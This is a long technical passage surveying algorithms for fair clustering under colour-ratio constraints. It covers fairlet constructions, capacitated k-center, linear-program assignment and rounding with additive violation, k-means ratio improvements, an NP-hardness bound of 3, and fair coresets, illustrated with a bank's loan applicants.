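Under exact preservation, the colour counts determine how many fairlets there are and what each one contains. Under intervals, they determine neither. Suppose the bank wants reds to make up between 40% and 45% of every cluster. The fair sets that do not split into smaller fair sets then come in four kinds:

| Reds | Blues | Size | Share of reds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
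| 2 | 3 | 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 44.4% |
| 9 | 11 | 20 | 45% |

A cluster of 42 reds and 58 blues could, for example, consist of six fairlets of five points and ten of seven, or of eleven fairlets of five and five of nine. An algorithm has to choose how many fairlets of each kind to build and which points go into them. Bercea and colleagues reported in 2018 that they did not know how to find good fairlets in this setting, even for k-center.

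Pairwise fairness with a whole number t has a simpler structure. If the rarest colour in a cluster has s points, every other colour has between s and t·s. The cluster therefore splits into s fairlets, each with one point of the rarest colour and between one and t points of every other colour. But with t = 2, there are still seven possible compositions for three colours and 31 for five. The rarest colour can also differ between clusters, so the hubs for the whole dataset cannot all come from one colour.

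### Exact fairlets from capacitated clustering

For exact ratios, Rösner and Schmidt (2018) developed a general construction that works with any number of colours. It uses capacitated clustering, in which each centre can serve only a limited number of points. Their paper, *Privacy preserving clustering with constraints*, is mainly about anonymity, which requires a minimum number of people in every cluster.

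Suppose the bank has 900 red, 1,000 blue and 1,100 green applicants. The greatest common divisor is 100, so there are 100 fairlets, each with nine reds, ten blues and eleven greens. For k-center, the construction has four steps:

1. Use a capacitated k-center algorithm to divide the reds into 100 groups of nine, each with a centre.
2. Make ten copies of each centre, and match the blues to the copies so that the longest distance is as small as possible.
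3. Match the greens in the same way, with eleven copies of each centre.
4. Combine each red group with the blues and greens matched to its centre.

The red groups from the first step may differ greatly from the groups of reds in the best fairlets, so it isn't obvious that the blues and greens will have a suitable centre nearby. Hall's marriage theorem, which gives a condition for a perfect matching to exist, solves this problem. Any W of the best fairlets contain 9W reds, which cannot fit into fewer than W computed groups. By the theorem, each of the best fairlets can therefore be paired with a different computed group that shares at least one red with it.

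A blue point in one of the best fairlets is linked to the centre of the corresponding group through the red point that the fairlet and the group share. The blue and red points are in the same cluster of the best fair clustering, so they are at most 2·OPT apart, where OPT is the radius of that clustering. Bercea and colleagues explain that the red point is at most 10·OPT from the group's centre. Khuller and Sussmann's capacitated algorithm has a ratio of 5, but this doubles because the best centres for the red points may have another colour.

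The fairlets therefore have a radius of at most 12·OPT. Merging them with a colour-blind k-center algorithm adds 2·OPT, for a total approximation ratio of 14. If the centres must come from a separate list, as when a city assigns pupils to existing schools, the ratio is 15.

Later in 2018, Bercea and colleagues lowered the ratio from 14 to 5 by rounding the solution of a linear program instead of building fairlets. In July 2026, Arutyunova and colleagues still listed 5 as the best ratio for exact preservation with several colours.

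### Why this does not settle k-median

The same four steps work for k-median if the first one uses a capacitated k-median algorithm and the matchings minimise total distance. Bercea and colleagues calculate that if this algorithm has approximation ratio α, the cost of the fairlets is at most (2α + 1)·OPT with two colours and (3α + 3)·OPT with any number of colours. OPT is now the k-median cost of the best fair clustering. A constant α would therefore give a constant ratio for exact fair k-median.

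As of Vakilian's 2026 paper, however, the best known approximation ratio for capacitated k-median was still O(log k). An O(log k) algorithm would not help much in the first step, because that step needs one centre for every fairlet. The approximation ratio would therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of fairlets, and that logarithm can be almost as large as the log n of the tree method.

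Other routes to a constant approximation ratio face the obstacle that a good enough algorithm for fair k-median would also improve on what is known for capacitated k-median, where each of k centres can serve at most u clients. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues show this by turning a capacitated problem into a fair one with two colours.

1. Replace every client with a large number W of blue points at the same location.
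2. Put k red points together at a distant location.
3. Allow at most u·W blues for every red in a cluster.

Every cluster of blues needs at least one red, and each red allows up to u·W blues, exactly enough to represent u clients. A red therefore acts like a centre with capacity u. Moving the reds to the clusters adds some distance, but this is negligible compared with the blues' total if W is large enough. The W copies of one client might be assigned to different centres, but keeping them together does not increase the total distance, by a flow argument.

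A fair k-median algorithm with approximation ratio α would give an algorithm for capacitated k-median with a ratio arbitrarily close to α. The construction uses an extremely lopsided colour ratio, with t = u·W, so it does not rule out guarantees that get worse as t grows, such as the factor of t for 1:t fairlets.

### Groups of equal size

If all colours have the same number of points, exact fairlets contain one point of each colour. The capacitated step is then unnecessary, because every red can be the centre of its own group of one. The algorithm of Böhm and colleagues matches each of the other colours to the reds separately, then combines the points matched to the same red.

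Building the fairlets one colour at a time may miss the best ones. Crama and Spieksma proved in 1992 that finding the best groups of three is already NP-hard, even when the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. But a short calculation shows that matching is only a little worse. Let m be the number of colours and Cᵢ the total distance from the points of colour i to their centres in the best fair clustering, so that the Cᵢ add up to OPT. Let a be the anchor colour, to which we match all the others.

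Each cluster in the best clustering has as many points of colour i as of colour a, so these can be paired within the cluster. The distance between two partners is at most the sum of their distances to the centre, so the best matching between the two colours costs at most Cᵢ + Cₐ. Adding this up over the m − 1 other colours gives

decomposition cost ≤ OPT + (m − 2)·Cₐ

The algorithm tries every colour as the anchor, including the one with the smallest Cₐ, which is at most OPT/m. With that anchor, the fairlets cost at most (2 − 2/m)·OPT, which is OPT for two colours and (4/3)·OPT for three. Clustering m copies of each anchor point costs at most β·m·Cₐ ≤ β·OPT, where β is the approximation ratio of the colour-blind algorithm. The total is therefore at most (β + 2 − 2/m)·OPT, which is below the published bound of (β + 2)·OPT for any number of colours.

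When the groups have unequal counts, the anchor colour can no longer be chosen freely. If there are two blues and three greens for every red, only red can provide exactly one anchor for each fairlet, and the reds may be the points furthest from the centres. A similar calculation then bounds the cost of the fairlets by (f − 1)·OPT, where f is the number of points in each fairlet (six in this example). This bound is reasonable for small fairlets, but f can be large when one group is rare.

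### Several groups of different sizes

Other k-median algorithms handle unequal groups without building fairlets. *Fair Representation Clustering with Several Protected Classes* handles any interval constraints without violating them. Like Vakilian's later method, it moves every point to the nearest centre of a colour-blind clustering and embeds the centres in a random tree. This gives an approximation ratio of O(log k).

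All the points now lie at k locations, and two points of the same colour at the same location are interchangeable. For each location, the algorithm therefore needs only the number of points of each colour, a list of m numbers called a profile. It finds the best fair assignment in the tree by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of the tree first and reuses the results for larger parts.

The drawback is the huge number of profiles the algorithm has to consider. If the bank's ten thousand applicants belong to five groups of 2,000, a cluster can have about 3 × 10¹⁶ different profiles. But the method accepts almost any rule about what a cluster may contain. For example, the bank could require that three disadvantaged groups together make up at least a third of every cluster.

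A faster version is possible when the ratios must be preserved exactly. It starts from an assignment that nearly meets them, then reassigns a number of points that depends on k and the fairlet size f but not on n. The speed advantage disappears when the group sizes have no common factor, because f then equals n.

Bandyapadhyay and colleagues obtained the first polynomial-time guarantee for pairwise fair k-median with any number of unequal groups. They keep the centres of a clustering that ignores colour and use a linear program to estimate how many points of each colour every centre should receive. Rounding these numbers makes some clusters slightly exceed the limits, and the algorithm repairs them by moving a number of points proportional to k·m·t. Each moved point travels at most about k times D, where D is the longest distance that the linear program allows between a point and its centre.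 Since D is at most a constant times OPT, the approximation ratio is O(k²·m·t).

For five clusters, three groups and t = 2, the product k²·m·t is 150. The bound allows for the case where a single distance could make up most of the total, which is unlikely with thousands of people. In tests on four public datasets, the increase in total distance due to fairness grew with the number of clusters but stayed far below the bound. Vakilian has since used a tree on the centres to reduce the approximation ratio for pairwise fairness to O(log k).

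| k-median rule | Method | Ratio | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact, groups of equal size | Böhm and colleagues | β + 2 | polynomial |
| Any intervals | *Fair Representation Clustering with Several Protected Classes* | O(log k) | n^O(m) |
| Exact, fairlets of f points | *Fair Representation Clustering with Several Protected Classes* | O(log k) | (k·f)^O(m)·log n, plus a polynomial in n |
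| Pairwise, factor t | Bandyapadhyay and colleagues | O(k²·m·t) | polynomial |

These results assume that everyone belongs to exactly one group. If groups can overlap, as sex and race do, pairwise fair k-median becomes much harder. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues prove that even with two clusters, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of n^(1−ε) for any constant ε > 0, unless P = NP. Their proof relies on the difficulty of splitting people into two clusters that each include someone from every group, when there are many overlapping groups of three.

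### Reaching an exact ratio by leaving points out

Arutyunova and colleagues return to fairlets and handle ratios that do not divide evenly by leaving some points, called outliers, out of the clustering. Removing two of the 51 blues in the opening example leaves 49 of each colour, which form 49 pairs. With 100 reds and 201 blues, removing one blue allows every fairlet to have one red and two blues.

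Their main algorithm builds fairlets with one point of the rarest colour and tᵢ points of every other colour i. To choose tᵢ automatically, it divides the count of colour i by the count of the rarest colour and rounds down. Every point of the rarest colour serves as the anchor of one fairlet. The rest of the construction resembles the one for equal groups:

1. For each other colour i, connect its points to the anchors that lie within a threshold distance. Compute a maximum flow in which each point sends at most one unit and each anchor collects at most tᵢ.
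2. Search for the smallest threshold at which every anchor collects its full number of points.
3. Glue together the groups that share an anchor. For the ratio 1:1:2:4, each anchor belongs to a pair, a triple and a group of five, which together make a fairlet of eight points.
4. Declare all points that sent no flow to be outliers.
5. Run Gonzalez's greedy k-center method on the anchors, and assign each fairlet to the centre nearest its anchor.

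If nᵢ is the number of points of colour i and n₁ is the number of anchors, the algorithm leaves out nᵢ − tᵢ·n₁ points of colour i and none of the rarest colour. By the theorem, the radius of its clustering is at most four times that of the best clustering with the same ratio and the same numbers of outliers. As in the 2017 flow method for k-center, the fairlets and the greedy method each contribute 2 to this factor.

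A small example shows that the factor can be 4. Suppose two reds lie at −1 and 1 on a line, two blues at 0 and a third blue at 3, with k = 1. The best solution leaves out the blue at 3 and has radius 1 around a centre at 0. The algorithm's search sets the threshold to twice the distance it is testing, so the first threshold that works is 2. The flow may then pair the red at 1 with the blue at 3 and leave out one of the blues at 0. If the greedy method picks the red at −1 as the centre, the radius is 4.

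The algorithm takes its centres only from the rarest colour. Allowing any point in a fairlet to be a centre raises the worst-case ratio to 8. The algorithm's solution and the optimal one may leave out different blues, so a blue that the algorithm keeps may be far from every optimal centre, and the greedy method tends to pick remote points. The rarest colour doesn't have this problem, because both solutions include all of its points.

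The paper also proves guarantees for other cases, all for k-center:

| Target ratio | Points left out | Approximation ratio | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1, equal counts | none | 3 | O(n³) |
| 1:t₂:…:tₘ | surplus of every colour except the rarest | 4 | O(n^(2+o(1))·log n) |
| t₁:t₂:…:tₘ | surplus of every colour except the first | 14 | O(n^(2+o(1))·log n) |
| 1:1, two colours | a chosen number from both colours | 11 | O(n⁵) |

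The method in the third row uses the capacitated construction and requires the number of points of the first colour to be a multiple of t₁. In the last row, the user can allow more outliers than the ratio requires, so that the algorithm can also drop remote points that would increase the radius.

### How many people are left out

The number of outliers depends on how close the real ratio is to the rounded one. Arutyunova and colleagues divided census records into samples of 600 people, with sex as the protected attribute. One sample had 404 people of one sex and 196 of the other, which rounds down to 2:1 and leaves out 12 people. Another had 399 and 201, which is just below 2:1, so it rounds down to 1:1 and leaves out 198 people, a third of the sample.

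Rounding down causes most of this loss. Removing only three people from the second sample, one from the larger group and two from the smaller, would leave 398 and 199, which is exactly 2:1. The main algorithm can't do this because it never removes anyone from the smallest group.

With several groups, fairlets can become too large to be useful. One census sample had five racial groups, with 8, 9, 21, 63 and 499 people. Only 16 people are left out, but each fairlet has 73 members, so there can be at most eight clusters. In another sample, one group had a single member, so the whole sample is one fairlet and nobody is left out.

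For two groups, the researchers ran their algorithm on 385 samples from four datasets. They compared it with the 2017 fairlet method after removing the same number of people at random. These are the average radii with ten clusters on three of the datasets, after rescaling all features:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Outliers chosen by flow | Outliers chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
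| Bank | marital status | 0.829 | 0.973 |
| Census | sex | 0.951 | 1.653 |
| Income | sex | 2.130 | 2.222 |

The reduction is 42% on the census data but only 4% on the income data. The choice of outliers doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the new method also restricts centres to the smaller group. When the researchers applied that restriction to the 2017 method, its radius fell considerably, though the new method still did better.

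The measured radius also covers only the people who were kept. People unlike anyone in the smallest group are hard to match within the threshold, so they are more likely to become outliers. Removing them lowers the radius without improving anyone's place in a cluster. A lottery would give everyone in the larger group the same chance of exclusion, but the clusters would usually be less compact.

### What happens to the people left out

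With two colours, the applicants left out all have the same colour, so they amount to one more cluster with a balance of 0. If they get worse terms than everyone else, the bank has recreated the kind of disparity it wanted to avoid. The larger group isn't always the advantaged one. If 600 women and 400 men apply and the target is 1:1, all 200 people left out are women.

If there are few outliers, adding them back to their nearest clusters does little harm. In the example with 49 reds and 51 blues, suppose both leftover blues join a cluster with ten people of each colour. Its balance falls from 1 to 10/12, or 0.83, which is still above the 0.8 required by the 80 percent rule. With 198 outliers in a sample of 600, some clusters could end up far from the target.

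Leaving people out is easier to justify when the task is to select some of them than when everyone needs a place. Arutyunova and colleagues mention committees and school zones among the uses of fair clustering. A committee leaves out most candidates anyway, but every child has to go to some school.

Accepting a slightly inexact ratio is often simpler. The 49 reds and 51 blues can form one cluster of 24 reds and 25 blues and another of 25 reds and 26 blues. Both have a balance of about 0.96, as does the whole set, and no point is left out.

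## Which methods do without fairlets, and what do they guarantee?

The main alternative to fairlets allows slightly inexact colour ratios. An algorithm that ignores colour chooses k centres, and a second step assigns the points to those centres so that each cluster meets its colour limits or misses them by only a few points. *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* (Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) presents this approach, which Bercea and colleagues developed independently. It works for any number of groups, and unlike the approximation ratio for 1:t fairlets, its ratio doesn't grow with the permitted imbalance.

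The approach also suits problems in which the centres already exist, such as assigning pupils to a city's schools.

### Fair assignment as a linear program

Once the centres are chosen, assigning points to them fairly is still hard. Bercea and colleagues prove that for k-center, finding a fair assignment within a factor of less than 3 of the best one is NP-hard. Both papers therefore first solve an easier problem, in which a point may belong partly to several clusters.

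Let S be the set of k centres, Pᵢ the set of points of colour i, and lᵢ and uᵢ the lower and upper limits on that colour's share of each cluster. Each unknown x(p, c) is the share of point p assigned to centre c.

```
minimise     Σp Σc  d(p, c) · x(p, c)

subject to   Σc x(p, c) = 1                          for every point p

             li · Σp x(p, c)  ≤  Σp in Pi x(p, c)
                              ≤  ui · Σp x(p, c)     for every centre c

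and colour i

             x(p, c) ≥ 0                             for every p and c
```

The sum Σp x(p, c) is the size of the cluster at c, so the middle lines are the usual colour limits. For k-means, squared distances replace the distances. For k-center, the algorithm excludes every point-centre pair further apart than some threshold, and searches for the smallest threshold at which the constraints still have a solution.

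An assignment is integral if every share is 0 or 1. A fractional assignment may divide a point, for example by giving 30% of it to one centre and 70% to another. Finding an integral assignment requires solving an integer program, and the solver that Bera and colleagues used could not solve one for 40,000 records within an hour. Allowing fractions turns the problem into a linear program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. The linear program is also fairly small, with 50,000 shares to determine for ten thousand applicants and five clusters, while the matching method for fairlets has to consider up to 25 million red-blue pairs.

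In the example on a line, the reds are at 0, 1, 2 and 10 and the blues at 3, 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the colour-blind algorithm puts its centres at 1 and 11. An optimal assignment to these centres with a balance of 1 moves the reds at 1 and 2 to the centre at 11, which raises the total distance from 8 to 26. Merging fairlets gave 28 before the centre moved.

No point had to be divided in this example, and none ever has to be when two colours are perfectly balanced. Each red point can send one unit through a centre to a blue point, so the program is a flow problem, and some optimal flow uses only whole numbers. With other ratios or more groups, fractions may be unavoidable.

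### Why the colour-blind centres are good enough

The colour-blind algorithm may have chosen its centres badly for a fair clustering, but Bera and colleagues show that the damage is limited. Let c(p) be the centre in S nearest to point p, and c\*(p) the centre of p's cluster in the best fair clustering. Take each cluster of that best clustering and send all of it to the centre in S nearest to its own centre. If g(p) is the centre where p ends up, then

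d(p, g(p)) ≤ d(p, c\*(p)) + d(c\*(p), g(p))

≤ d(p, c\*(p)) + d(c\*(p), c(p))

≤ 2d(p, c\*(p)) + d(p, c(p))

The second step holds because g(p) is the centre in S nearest to c\*(p), so c(p) can't be nearer. The other two steps use the triangle inequality.

Let β be the approximation ratio of the colour-blind algorithm, and OPT the k-median cost of the best fair clustering. Summed over all points, the reassignment costs at most (β + 2)·OPT. The new clusters are unions of fair clusters, so they are fair too. Carrying out the reassignment would require knowing the best fair clustering, but it is a feasible solution to the linear program, so the program's optimum costs no more than this bound.

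Bercea and colleagues used the same inequality to merge fairlets, where the ratio was twice the factor for the fairlets plus the ratio of the colour-blind algorithm. Here the optimal clusters replace the fairlets. Their factor is 1 because they occur only in the proof, so no algorithm has to find them.

For k-median, Bercea and colleagues obtained a ratio of 4.675 in 2018 by adding 2 to the best colour-blind ratio of the time, 2.675. Any improvement in the colour-blind ratio lowers the total by the same amount, so the OpenAI model's ratio of 1 + 2/e + ε brings it down to 3 + 2/e + ε, or about 3.74. The added 2, more than half of the new total, comes from keeping the colour-blind centres, and better k-median algorithms can't reduce it.

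For two equally large groups in perfect balance, fairlets achieve a ratio of β + 1 when the representatives are well chosen, which is better than β + 2. For 1:t fairlets, the published ratio is β + t, which equals β + 2 at t = 2 and is worse for larger t.

### Rounding and additive violation

The linear program may split a person between clusters. Both papers' methods round these shares to 0 or 1 in a way that keeps every cluster close to its limits and doesn't raise the total distance. If the bank assigned each person at random, with the shares as probabilities, the clusters would meet the limits only on average.

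If there are 49 red and 51 blue applicants and every cluster must preserve that ratio exactly, any integral solution puts them all in one cluster. The linear program can split one red and one blue applicant between two clusters, giving each 24.5 reds and 25.5 blues. After rounding, one cluster might have 24 reds and 26 blues, and the other 25 of each.

Bercea and colleagues round the linear program's fractional solution with a minimum-cost flow. Each point sends one unit to a centre, through a node that collects all units of its colour for that centre. If the linear program assigns 24.5 reds to the centre, the flow must send it 24 or 25. The same rule applies to the size of the whole cluster. The fractional solution meets all these bounds, which are whole numbers, so there is an integral flow with no higher cost than the fractional solution.

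"On the Cost of Essentially Fair Clusterings" calls a clustering essentially fair if some fractional assignment meets every limit exactly, and rounding that assignment's numbers up or down gives the size of each cluster and the number of points of each colour in it. The bound on cluster size keeps the rounding errors for different colours from adding up. In one of the paper's examples, the dataset has a majority colour with 500 points and 50 minority colours with ten points each, and at most one minority colour can disappear from a cluster of 100 points.

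Other papers measure additive violation against the limits for the cluster as it is after rounding, which gives larger numbers for the same result. Suppose a cluster has size N and nᵢ points of colour i before rounding, and N′ and nᵢ′ afterwards. Each number changes by less than 1, so

nᵢ′ > nᵢ − 1 ≥ lᵢ·N − 1 > lᵢ·N′ − (1 + lᵢ)

The cluster falls short of its lower limit by less than 1 + lᵢ points and, by the same argument, exceeds its upper limit by less than 1 + uᵢ. Both amounts are at most 2, so Cheng and colleagues state that the violation is at most 2 for a flow with the same bounds. Bera and colleagues use an older rounding technique for groups that don't overlap, and prove that the violation is at most 3.

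The flow doesn't work for overlapping groups, because a black woman would have to pass through the nodes for women and for black applicants at once. For this case Bera and colleagues use iterative rounding. Let Δ be the largest number of groups that any person belongs to, so Δ = 2 if the protected attributes are sex and race. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Solve the linear program, with each group's count and each cluster's size bounded by its original fractional value rounded down and up.
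2. Assign every point that has a share of 1 to its centre, and delete all shares of 0.
3. Drop the bound on any count that has at most 2(Δ + 1) fractional shares left.
4. Stop if every point has a centre.

Dropping a bound in step 3 causes only a small violation because few points in that count are still undecided. The sizes can be off by up to 2Δ + 1 and the group counts by up to 2Δ + 2, so the total violation is at most 4Δ + 3. For sex and race, Δ = 2, so the violation is at most 11 people.

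In practice the violation was much smaller, at most 3.02 people. Bera and colleagues tested three datasets with two protected attributes each and between two and ten clusters. Their main limits required each group's share of a cluster to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times its share of the dataset. Colour-blind k-means missed these limits by up to 773 people on census data with 32,561 records. More than 99% of the linear program's solution was already integral, so the algorithm never had to solve more than two or three programs.

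An additive violation of three people hardly matters in a cluster of 2,000 applicants, but it could remove every red applicant from a cluster of nine that should contain three. Vakilian similarly objects that in a small cluster, a violation of even one point can make a group disappear. Fairlets avoid this problem because their guarantee holds for clusters of any size.

### Why the violation is hard to avoid

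Rounding without violating the balance requirement can give a much larger total distance than the linear program's optimum. Suppose two centres are one unit apart and every applicant is at one of them. The first centre has two reds and five blues, and the second has two reds and three blues. Every cluster must have a balance of at least 1/2.

The first cluster is half a red applicant short. The linear program moves half a red from the second centre to the first, at a cost of 1/2. The first cluster then has 2.5 reds and 5 blues, and the second has 1.5 reds and 3 blues. Moving a whole red would leave the second centre with one red and three blues, which breaks the limit. The cheapest integral solution instead moves one blue to the second centre, at a cost of 1.

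For a required balance of 1/t, the same construction gives a fractional cost of 1/t and an integral cost of 1. With m groups and t of at least 2, Vakilian proves that the best integral solution can cost (m − 1)·t times as much as the fractional one, even with two centres on a line. A method analysed only by comparing its cost with the linear program's therefore can't have a constant ratio unless it allows some violation of the balance requirement. In the example, leaving everyone in place has zero cost and exceeds the limit on blues by a third of a person.

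Vakilian's method, which uses a tree on the centres, avoids the linear program and never violates the limits. For pairwise fairness with a whole number t, each centre gets a quota h and must receive between h and t·h points from every group. Every such cluster is fair, and every fair cluster fits a quota equal to its smallest group count. With t = 2, for example, a cluster with three, five and four points from three groups fits a quota of 3, which allows three to six points from each group.

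The quotas of the centres in one branch of the tree can be summed, and if they total H, the branch can hold any number of points between H and t·H from each group. The algorithm therefore stores one number per branch, while the earlier tree method had to process every combination of group counts. Storing a second number per branch extends the method to fractional t, including 5/4, which corresponds to the 80 percent rule.

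This gives a ratio of O(log k) for k-median and O(k·log k) for k-means. For k-means with more than two groups and t above 1, it is the first polynomial-time guarantee without violation. A constant ratio without violation is possible if the running time can be exponential in the number of clusters and groups. According to Bandyapadhyay and colleagues, the 2020 paper *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* achieves this for interval limits in time (k·m)^O(k·m)·n^O(1).

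### From 9 to 5 for k-means

For k-means, keeping the colour-blind centres has a higher price. The inequality for single points still holds, but the objective adds up squared distances. If the distances of all points to their centres form one long list of numbers, the square root of the k-means cost is the length of that list as a vector. Lengths of vectors obey the triangle inequality, so

√cost ≤ 2√OPT + √(β·OPT)

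Squaring gives a ratio of (2 + √β)². In a fixed number of dimensions, known algorithms bring β arbitrarily close to 1, so the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 9.

Bera and colleagues state their k-means ratio as β + 2 because they take the square root of the objective. They invite a comparison with the fairlet method of Schmidt and colleagues, whose ratio of 5.5β + 1 refers to the sum of squares. If β is also measured on that scale, the ratio of Bera and colleagues becomes (2 + √β)². The fairlet method has the better ratio when β is below about 1.89 (6.5 against 9 at β = 1), but it covers only two groups of equal size. Bercea and colleagues use a looser argument to get a k-means ratio of 62.856. With the same colour-blind algorithm, (2 + √β)² would give about 20.4.

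Colour-blind centres can double the cost of a balanced clustering. Suppose ten red points lie at 0 and ten blue points at 2, and the bank wants two perfectly balanced clusters. Colour-blind k-means puts its centres at 0 and 2, with a cost of 0. Balance then requires each red to share a centre with a blue, so one point in each pair is two units from its centre. Its squared distance is 4, and the ten pairs cost 40. Placing both centres at 1 would reduce the cost to 20. Moving each centre to the average of its balanced cluster achieves this here, but doesn't improve the general guarantee.

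Song, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Relax and Merge*, take the colour limits into account before choosing the centres. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List many candidate centres, so that every subset of the data has a candidate close to its average.
2. Solve the fair assignment program with all candidates as centres and no limit on their number.
3. Replace each resulting cluster by its centroid, weighted by the cluster's size, and run a colour-blind k-means algorithm on the centroids.
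4. Solve the fair assignment program again for the k centres found, and round the shares.

Step 2 in effect produces fractional fairlets, which meet the limits exactly. In the example with ten red and ten blue points, the candidates include a point at or near 1, and the program assigns all twenty points to it.

The clusters in step 2 have an objective value of at most (1 + ε)·OPT, because the candidates include a good centre for every cluster of the best fair clustering. The whole method has a ratio of 4β + 1, up to a small ε, which approaches 5 in fixed dimension. For equally large groups in perfect balance, Song and colleagues also have a version without any violation, with a ratio of 6β + 2, which approaches 8.

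### From 5 to 3

Cheng and colleagues lower the ratio to 3 by adding a penalty when they choose the small clusters, or fragments. In the simple case where β = 1 and ε is ignored, let C be the cost of the fragments, measured from their centroids, and M the cost of the best ordinary k-means clustering of the weighted centroids. The final cost is at most C + M, by the centroid formula for k-means.

The question is how large M can be. When several fragments share a point p, the merge step replaces it with p̄, the average of their centroids, weighted by p's share in each fragment. Suppose p is at 0 on a line and belongs half to each of two fragments. If their centroids are at −1 and 1, then p̄ is still 0. If both are at 1, then p̄ = 1. The point adds the same amount to C in both cases, but it moves only in the second.

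The move does harm if it leads away from the centre that p has in the best fair clustering. If that centre is at −3, the squared distance grows from 9 to 16. If it is at 3, the squared distance falls to 4. Two sums over all points measure this effect, where s(p) is p's centre in the best fair clustering:

- the drift, D = Σ ‖p̄ − p‖², which records how far the points move, and
- the alignment, E = Σ (p̄ − p)·(p − s(p)), which is positive if they tend to move away from their best centres.

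Expanding the squares gives M ≤ C + OPT + 2E. Without further information, we can only bound E by OPT, up to ε. Then M is at most 4·OPT and the final cost is at most 5·OPT, which is the ratio of Song and colleagues.

No algorithm can measure E, because the best centres are unknown. But if E is large, mixing a little of the best fair clustering into the current solution would pull the points back and sharply reduce the drift. The 2026 method therefore minimises C + D/2 instead of C alone. (For general β, the weight of the drift is β/(1 + β).) At the minimum, no such mixture can lower the sum any further. When one mixes in a small share of the best clustering, C changes at the rate OPT − C and D at the rate −2(D + E), so

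(OPT − C) − (D + E) ≥ 0, or C + D + E ≤ OPT

Substituting this into the earlier bound gives

final cost ≤ C + M ≤ 2C + OPT + 2E ≤ 3·OPT − 2D ≤ 3·OPT

For general β, the ratio is 2β + 1 + ε. Rounding then adds a violation of at most 2, or at most 4Δ + 3 if groups overlap.

The drift isn't linear in the shares, so a single linear program can't minimise the sum. Cheng and colleagues solve a series of about (β/ε)² programs, each of which improves the current solution slightly. In fixed dimension, each program has on the order of n² variables, or at least a hundred million for ten thousand applicants. For now, the result therefore matters mainly for theory.

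In high dimensions, β is further from 1. Cheng and colleagues cite a new colour-blind algorithm with a ratio of 3 + ln 2 + ε, or about 3.69. If that algorithm also works for weighted points, their method has a ratio of about 8.4, compared with 15.4 for keeping the colour-blind centres and 15.8 for *Relax and Merge*.

### Why nobody can do better than 3 in general

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed δ > 0, approximating fair k-means within a factor of 3 − δ is NP-hard, even if all points lie on a line and may be split between clusters. Ordinary k-means on a line can be solved exactly in polynomial time, so the colour limits cause the hardness.

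The proof starts from a problem called label cover. Each node of a graph gets a label, and each edge is satisfied only by certain pairs of labels at its ends. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which all edges can be satisfied from graphs in which only a tiny fraction can.

Each possible label of a node becomes a pair of heavy points on the line, one unit apart and each of weight M. A node with 100 labels would need 200 centres to have one at every heavy point, but only 199 are available. One pair therefore has to share a centre at its midpoint, which adds 2M·(1/2)² = M/2 to the objective. That pair determines the node's label. Light points and colour limits then force neighbouring nodes to have compatible labels.

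If some choice of labels satisfies every edge, each node can use a single label at a cost of M/2. Otherwise, most nodes can satisfy the colour limits only by using fractions of points to spread their choice over many labels. A pair that keeps both centres but carries a share s of the choice costs at least M·s/(1 + s). With 100 labels and equal shares, the other 99 pairs add about 0.98M, bringing the total to 1.48M, or 2.96 times the cost of a single choice. This factor approaches 3 as the number of labels grows, so an algorithm with a ratio below 3 could distinguish the two kinds of graph.

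The construction uses overlapping groups whose number grows with the dataset, so it doesn't show that 3 is the best possible ratio for two colours, or for any small number of separate groups. A better ratio may still be possible for a bank that protects only one attribute. The theorem also covers only solutions that meet the fairness limits exactly, which leaves open what an algorithm could achieve with a small additive violation.

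### Fair coresets

Linear programs and flows become slow on millions of points, so other methods first shrink the data to a coreset, a small weighted set of points on which every candidate clustering has nearly the same cost as on the full data. Schmidt and colleagues adapted coresets to fair clustering in 2018. For every set of k centres and every table that fixes how many points of each colour go to each centre, the minimum assignment cost on a fair coreset must be between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the minimum on the full data.

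Once the table is fixed, the points of each colour can be assigned optimally without regard to the other colours, and the total cost is the sum over the colours. It is therefore enough to summarise each colour separately and combine the summaries.

One way to summarise the red points for k-median starts from a rough colour-blind clustering of them. The method draws rings around each centre, each twice as wide as the one inside it, and divides every ring into cells whose width is about ε times the ring's radius. It then replaces all the reds in a cell with a single point weighted by their number. This moves the reds by a total of about ε times the cost of the rough clustering, so by the triangle inequality, the cost of any assignment changes by at most that amount. With about log n rings around each of k centres and (1/ε)^d cells in each ring, the summary has on the order of k·log n·(1/ε)^d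 points for each colour.

Fair coresets can also be merged, which makes them useful when the data arrive in a stream. Suppose the bank has one coreset for January's applicants and another for February's. Any table for both months is the sum of a January table and a February table, and the cost is the sum of the two costs. Each coreset estimates its month's cost to within a factor of 1 ± ε, so their union estimates the combined cost to within the same factor. The bank can then shrink the union again and discard the original records. Each round of shrinking adds some error, but if the coresets are merged in pairs, and the results are merged in pairs until one coreset remains, each record goes through only about log n rounds.

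Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi removed the dependence of coreset size on the number of points n in *Coresets for Clustering with Fairness Constraints* (2019). Their coresets have O(Γ·k²·ε^−d) points for k-median and O(Γ·k³·ε^−(d+1)) for k-means, where Γ is the number of combinations of groups that people belong to. For example, two sexes and five racial groups give up to ten combinations. The exponential growth with the dimension d is a serious limitation. With five clusters, two groups and ε = 0.1, the k-median formula gives 5,000 points in two dimensions, ignoring constants, but five million in five dimensions, about twice the 2,458,285 records in the full census dataset. *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* avoids this growth by using random sampling.

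A coreset still needs a fair algorithm. Suppose 300 reds lie close together in one place and 300 blues in another. The coreset might consist of one red point and one blue point, each with a weight of 300. A colour-blind algorithm with k = 2 would put them in separate clusters, each with a balance of 0. A fair algorithm can divide the weights, for instance by sending 150 reds and 150 blues to each centre. With fairlets, a colour-blind algorithm would be enough, because every red would already be paired with a blue. However, a coreset changes the clustering cost by only a factor of 1 ± ε, while fairlets can raise it by a larger factor because they fix each point's partners before the centres are known.

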